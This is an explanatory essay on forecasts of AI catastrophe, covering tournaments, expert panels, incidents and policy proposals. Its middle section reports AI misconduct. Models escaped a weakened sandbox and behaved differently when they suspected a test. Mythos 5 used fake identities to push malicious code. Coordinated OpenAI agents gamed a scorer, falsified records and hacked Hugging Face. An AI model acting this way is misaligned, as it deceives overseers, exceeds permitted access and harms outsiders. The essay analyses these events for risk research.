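The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions.

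There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, swaps these numbers, but it also includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups of their own kind. Later they exchanged arguments with the other kind and could revise their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could win prizes for persuasive written arguments.

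For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. They did this because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. The method gives people a reason to understand views they don't share, but it cannot reveal a mistake everyone makes.

The table gives the median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from AI. Catastrophe means AI causes more than 10% of humans to die within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. About 30 AI experts answered these questions.

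| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. Participants who gave low numbers for extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places.

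Many superforecasters apparently thought the risk from AI deserved more attention than it was getting, even though they put it well below 1%. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes.

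### Why the groups did not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In the discussion below it, several participants offered explanations, including that reading other people's hasty notes took a lot of effort, that feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and that comment threads were a poor way to discuss complicated questions. One participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

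Some of the experts' concern may also reflect who took part. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project might be especially open to unusual ideas.

Another explanation, suggested by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

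In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar gives a reason to be cautious about treating this as evidence for the lower estimates. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, some participants estimated the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070.

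| Median estimate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is nine times the superforecasters', falling to six times if we assume AGI arrives, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens after that. Extending the forecast by another century reduces the ratio to little more than two.

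### What short-range accuracy can show

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

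| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. It reached that level in July 2025.

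*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt with a similar result. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most. After a year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts made larger mistakes about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Individuals in both groups typically did no better than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

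The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

Superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are still a reason for them to raise their risk estimates, since if they underestimated progress, they probably also expect AGI too late. But by their own estimates, becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their median for extinction by 2100 only from 0.225% to 1%. The figure might be somewhat higher if AGI came much earlier than 2070, because it would have longer to do harm before 2100, but it would probably still be well below the experts' 6%.

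The remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether advanced AI will have dangerous aims and whether people will manage to stop it. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge either question. Most evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from political and economic questions that were settled within two years.

Worried people can also be good at predicting AI progress. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, three quarters of whom thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were close to the results on most of the five benchmarks. They were less accurate about the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure. They also expected about three times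 too many Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem.

AI systems now make such forecasts too. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports was not statistically significant. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the institute's dashboard of catastrophic-risk forecasts by leading AI models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how quickly AI systems' forecasting skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. Extinction is an extreme case, and neither AI systems nor superforecasters have a record on it that anyone can check.

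### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that discussing AI alongside a dozen other subjects didn't give them enough time on it. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

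The project had eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Both sides learned to describe the other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

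The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Many AI takeovers would not meet this definition. On a less extreme question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

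Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the long-run risk. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

To measure a crux, the researchers estimated how far apart two people would be after each possible answer, then averaged those gaps, weighted by the probability of each answer. For a typical pair, one from each group, the METR question would narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect is small partly because the sceptics gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. A "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, but only to 1%.

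The two groups also wanted different evidence, so a finding that persuaded one might not persuade the other. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group's median estimate was a 40% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy. The sceptics' median was 30%.

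This agreement comes partly from counting more kinds of harm and partly from timing. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

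Many of these sceptics therefore seem to hold something like the long-horizon view. They expect society to change slowly, and some think AI will need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence before it can do great harm. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Concerned participants pointed out that large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and feared that humanity would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable.

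Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed and could explain themselves clearly, so their numbers don't show how common either position is. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director doubted that even 1,000 hours would have brought their views together. He also acknowledged that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

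### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, who include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. These experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, have answered regular rounds of questions since June 2025. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds.

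In those early waves, the panel expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario, but it later corrected this, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would say that the "rapid" scenario described the world in 2030. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

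Wave 8, in April and May 2026, covered AGI, which the institute defined as affordable AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on this question.

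The panel may still be underestimating the pace. The median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. This is the panel's most direct evidence on whether people expect things to go well, but it doesn't quite measure the good-median view, because someone can expect two good decades and still fear what comes later.

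### Large gains and a serious risk in the same scenario

In Wave 9, conducted in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a scenario of slow progress by 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

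| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With no scenario specified, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, closer to the forecasts for the slow scenario than for the rapid one. Panellists on both sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a tenth of humanity died. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the median expert's 62%.

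Estimates depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts ranked 24 kinds of AI risk. It puts the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under current trends above 10% for 18 of them. But a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms could count as catastrophic in that study, so comparing its figures with the 0.3% would make the two groups seem to disagree far more than they do.

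The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026 and covered the benefits of AI. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median forecast for annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. Under rapid progress, experts also expect advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% recently, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

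These gains are large, but much smaller than the doubled lifespans that justified such high risks in Jones's model. The panel also doubts that the gains would make people more satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their lives 5.44 on average in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. Panellists pointed out that the average had hardly moved during earlier upheavals, and some thought the new wealth would not be widely shared.

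The panel as a whole therefore expects rapid progress to bring both large benefits and a serious tail risk. That resembles the good-median view, but it does not follow that the typical panellist holds it. The medians come from separate questions, and the person in the middle on one may be far from the middle on another. Suppose a panel had three members:

| Panellist | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Life expectancy in 2100 |
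|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 95 |
| B | 10% | 85 |
| C | 30% | 120 |
| Median | 10% | 95 |

The medians match the real panel's answers for rapid progress, but none of the three people gave both median answers. Panellist A expects long lives and little danger, while B sees the danger but expects gains no larger than those in the slow scenario.

The institute avoided this problem when it estimated how much of the total danger comes from AI. It divided each panellist's estimate for an AI catastrophe by the same panellist's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Pairing each panellist's answers about risks and benefits would likewise show how many of them expect both.

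## Tests and incidents involving AI systems, and how each side reads them

Forecasters can only imagine how advanced AI will behave, but researchers can observe how current systems behave in safety tests and occasionally outside them. In 2026 Anthropic reported a large improvement in one of its tests, and OpenAI failed to notice that hundreds of its AI agents were attacking another company. Optimists and pessimists can each explain both events, so neither has done much to resolve their disagreement.

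### Better behaviour in tests

Developers often test AI systems in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low. Hopeful readers have good reason to be impressed by the twelvefold fall, since we would expect such a result if Barak is right that effort and investment can reduce misalignment.

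Pessimists doubt that the test shows what a model does when nobody is testing it. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

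A model that misbehaved every time this suspicion did not occur to it would misbehave in about 4% of cases, which is close to 3.1%. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 works this way, but a low rate of misbehaviour doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic also looks inside its models for suspicion that they are being tested. Its investigators use interpretability tools to examine records of test conversations, and a judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. These figures are lower than AISI's 96% partly because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

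Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, at 3.3%. Mythos 5.2's additional awareness therefore made little visible difference, which slightly favours the hopeful reading. But awareness could still explain much of both models' good behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, not even whether it improves or worsens it.

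In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used false identities to pressure a software developer to approve harmful code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them.

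Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the possibility of a simulation may not excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

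There is a reason for that recommendation, even though it may look unfair if pessimists also dismiss good behaviour because the model suspected a test. A model with bad aims could gain by hiding them, but a model with good aims would seldom gain by attacking someone. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because of awareness of being tested.

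### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found traces of the others, and one set up a message board.

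In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had a method that produced the hidden data for any task. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way, so they started looking for ways to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn more.

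About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. They did it mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The agents recognised in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task, but most joined quickly, partly to help their "peers", and at least one refused. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on.

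The agents' motive fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment, since they were cheating at their tasks rather than secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Some agents falsified parts of their own records, but whenever Wijk and colleagues saw them reason about this, the agents were trying to trick the scorer, not people.

The agents' cooperation is harder for Barak to explain, because his plan to have AI systems monitor one another assumes that they won't share a secret goal. These agents didn't need one, because hundreds of them, working on different tasks, had a common reason to cheat. The investigators also had to use OpenAI's own models to read the records. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong noticed that one of these models hadn't made clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

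Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned worried people against claiming too much. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes his suspicion that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If he is right, the attack does not show that such training fails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the main model was an internal research prototype never intended for release, but this does not establish whether his suspicion is correct. Shlegeris was also unsure whether alignment training would have prevented the attack, since released models cheat too.

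In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called the attack a textbook case of misalignment. He accepted several mitigating facts, including that agents given a hacking test will naturally think of hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. But companies train agents to succeed at tasks, and these agents pursued success in ways their makers did not intend. An AI can be misaligned even when, like these agents, it is only doing what somebody asked. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips.

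Alexander also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the limited damage as reassuring. Alexander replied that the outer edge of a hurricane may bring only light rain, but people who feel it have learned that the hurricane is real. The comparison works if AI systems that go wrong will do more harm as they become more capable, but less well if companies learn to contain them first.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, draws the most alarming conclusion. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far AI behaviour has moved, not the probability of takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models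 and gradually gain control of the company's work, including the development of its next systems. Governments might by then depend on those systems.

Each of these later steps works only if people keep failing to notice what is going on. The attack shows that OpenAI missed a great deal for several days, but it is weaker evidence that a company would keep missing this much for months. However, the agents made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra thinks they could easily have made more.

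The investigation had serious limits. It covered less than a week of the agents' activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into the company's systems continued after July 13. The investigators could not examine either of these.

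### Whether it was a warning shot

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and 80,000 Hours uses the same term in *'Warning shots' for AI*. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return, but his standard for one is much higher. He means an event that causes fear on the scale of September 11 or March 2020.

The break-in caused less fear than the start of the Covid pandemic. *Alone again*, an essay from the week after METR and Redwood published their findings, compares the two. In March 2020 its writer heard wedding guests discuss their plans for the spring, and days later the British government told almost everyone to stay at home. Schools closed and football stopped. After the METR findings, students began a new term, the football season started as usual, and most news outlets covered the story as technology news for a couple of days at most.

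Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's support for it triggered a sharp rise in public fear in September. Even then, people did not change their daily lives as they had in 2020. The break-in had killed nobody and had directly harmed few people outside the technology industry. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects companies and journalists to dismiss small failures as ordinary bugs, whatever the AI's motives.

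The people who build AI took it more seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help make it possible to slow the development of automated AI research, and lawsuits and bills followed.

OpenAI also stopped some of its work. Altman said in July that the company had paused training after the incident, but did not say which models were affected. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It also promised changes to its testing and monitoring, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* called the least it could do. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to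 the internet.

Pauses delay an AI company's work and cost it money, so they are better evidence of concern than a press statement. Alexander thought they counted against the theory that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger as marketing. An optimist can add that the company was learning from its failures, as Barak expects. A pessimist can answer that a model got past its restrictions again less than a month after OpenAI announced its changes, and that a few weeks of delay do not solve alignment.

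People also disagree about whether there will be a clearer warning. Cotra fears that this warning could be the last, because later agents may hide evidence of their actions better and companies may hide the problem. *Alone again* says more warnings are likely. Alexander expects a few more chances for a warning from systems short of superintelligence, but thinks a superintelligence would avoid giving one.

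### Whether people changed their estimates

Robins is one of the few people who have published comparable estimates from before and after these events. His p(doom) rose from 3.38% in mid-2025 to 17.42% in August 2026 (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*), mostly because he changed his method. His independent impression rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. He used to reduce that figure more than tenfold, partly because AI developers and government officials seemed calm. He now gives superforecasters' estimates a 60% weight and his own impression 40%. Under the old method, his new impression would have produced a p(doom) of about 4%.

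After the past year's incidents, in which capable models did things they admitted were wrong, he lowered his estimate of the chance that intelligence leads to moral goodness from 30% to 15%. But he raised from 20% to 30% his estimate of the chance that humans would identify and stop a misaligned AGI, because the dangers were appearing gradually and companies and officials were responding.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a larger change of mind but gives no new probability. Its writer, who works at an AI safety organisation, had put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, mostly expected job losses, surveillance and economic upheaval, and assumed society would have five to ten years to respond. After the break-in, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default path and thought society might have far less time. The writer still thinks humanity will more likely than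 not leave that path.

Some pessimists hardly changed their minds, or became more hopeful. According to Alexander, such events usually don't affect Yudkowsky because he has already imagined them so often. Someone who fully expected an event has no reason to revise an estimate when it happens. Kokotajlo became more optimistic after the July letter. Alexander reckons in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival rose by less than ten percentage points. Kokotajlo had put his p(doom) at 70 to 80% in April 2025, so a rise that small would still leave him expecting catastrophe.

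The best-known new figures are poor evidence of a shift. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's statement in full. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, so it doesn't show whether he expects a good future. The figure also isn't based on how dangerous today's models are. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself, which he said was happening faster than expected.

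In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of AISI, put the chance of doom at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. If he thought there was an 80% chance of that, his overall estimate would be at least 40%. When Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on June 29, before the break-in, Irving thought the companies' alignment plans might work, but found it alarming that nobody had a strong argument that they would. A 50% estimate fits that view, so he may not have changed his mind.

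Paul Christiano's September statement is also conditional. Axios quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He sounds more worried here than in 2023, when he estimated about a 50% chance of a takeover that nobody tried to prevent, but the statement doesn't include how likely he thinks better alignment is.

### Telling alignment from strategy

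Good behaviour in tests is what developers would see from a well-aligned model, and also from a misaligned one that recognises the tests and behaves well to gain their trust. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is the second kind, and both kinds would misbehave in 3% of recognisable tests. That estimate should stay at 20% however many of these tests the model passes.

A test that the model cannot recognise is much more informative. If a strategic model would misbehave in half of such tests and an aligned one in 3%, one pass lowers the estimated probability that the model is strategic from 20% to about 11%, and three passes lower it to about 3%. One failure raises it from 20% to about 81%.

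Researchers can compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't. cheema calls consistent behavior "evaluation invariance". If Mythos 5.2 stayed in its sandbox just as reliably when it didn't suspect a test, pessimists would have to take the 3.1% more seriously. If it behaved much worse, optimists would lose one of their best pieces of evidence. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found some worsening of this kind, so researchers cannot assume consistency.

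Even a consistent model would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares. They would want people to understand its motives before it had a real chance to take over the world. People with less extreme views could change their estimates just from learning what caused a model to misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies investigate which motives lie behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

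Researchers could investigate the cause of the break-in by giving the same prototype thorough alignment training, or removing the impossible tasks, and checking whether it still attacked outsiders when it had no reason to suspect a test. If either change reliably stopped the attacks, the cause would look like something developers can fix. If the model only became better at hiding them, the pessimists' account would look stronger. Outside researchers cannot run this experiment because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted research access to it. Even METR's investigators could not query it.

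## The policies that people with each view support

Governments and companies have to choose AI policies before researchers know whether alignment works. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, which follows fairly directly from their near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. People who expect a good future disagree much more about policy, even when their estimates of the risk are close. One wants the United States and China to slow AI down together, another runs a company that builds AI, and others favor defensive technology or narrow laws.

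### A worldwide halt

If superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, no company or country can protect itself just by being careful. Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has therefore drafted a treaty. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that members of Congress, among others, had asked them for concrete proposals, and admit that they are not policy experts. The full version, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI.

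MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles. The main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²² operations | Developers must report it, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training, more than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for narrow uses such as medicine |

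By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would ban training a new model with even a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

Countries would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could exceed that limit sooner only by linking it to others, and the treaty restricts research on how to do that.

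MIRI concentrates on chips because software is much harder to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But better algorithms would gradually let people train dangerous AI on fewer chips. The treaty would therefore ban or supervise research that makes training much more efficient, as well as research on faster chips.

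An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system by unanimous agreement. Either country could presumably block a ruling against itself, which would leave the other to act alone or withdraw. If someone tried to build superintelligence, the treaty would let members impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. Striking another country's data centre makes sense to someone who thinks the AI built there will otherwise kill everyone, but someone who puts that risk at 20% may be more afraid of the war that could follow.

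MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up direct lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance. People with a much lower p(doom) than MIRI's could support most of the early steps.

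American supporters of a ban also have a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

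The act would stop some of the world's leading developers, but companies in other countries could continue, so a national law cannot do what MIRI thinks is necessary. A legislator could also vote for the act without expecting doom, for example to protect jobs or limit the power of AI companies.

### Institutions for a slower danger

People who think the danger is decades away expect to have time to build institutions, and have less reason to accept limits as tight as those MIRI proposes now. Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models lead to AGI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI products should pass a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them.

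International rules can also start with particular uses of AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a group of AI safety organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its more than 300 signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, is worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2070.

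A gradual loss of control calls for different measures from a sudden takeover. MIRI's treaty would let companies and governments keep using existing AI, so they could continue to hand decisions over to it even if nobody trained a more powerful model. Some security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worried that institutions would lose track of what they had given to AI and their staff would forget how to do the work. Useful precautions would include keeping people trained, recording which decisions AI makes, and deciding in advance which ones it may not make.

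Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan recommend similar policies, although they are not part of the movement of people worried about AI catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine its effects. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better hospitals and more secure software help protect against many dangers, so people can support them without agreeing on a p(doom) or even estimating one.

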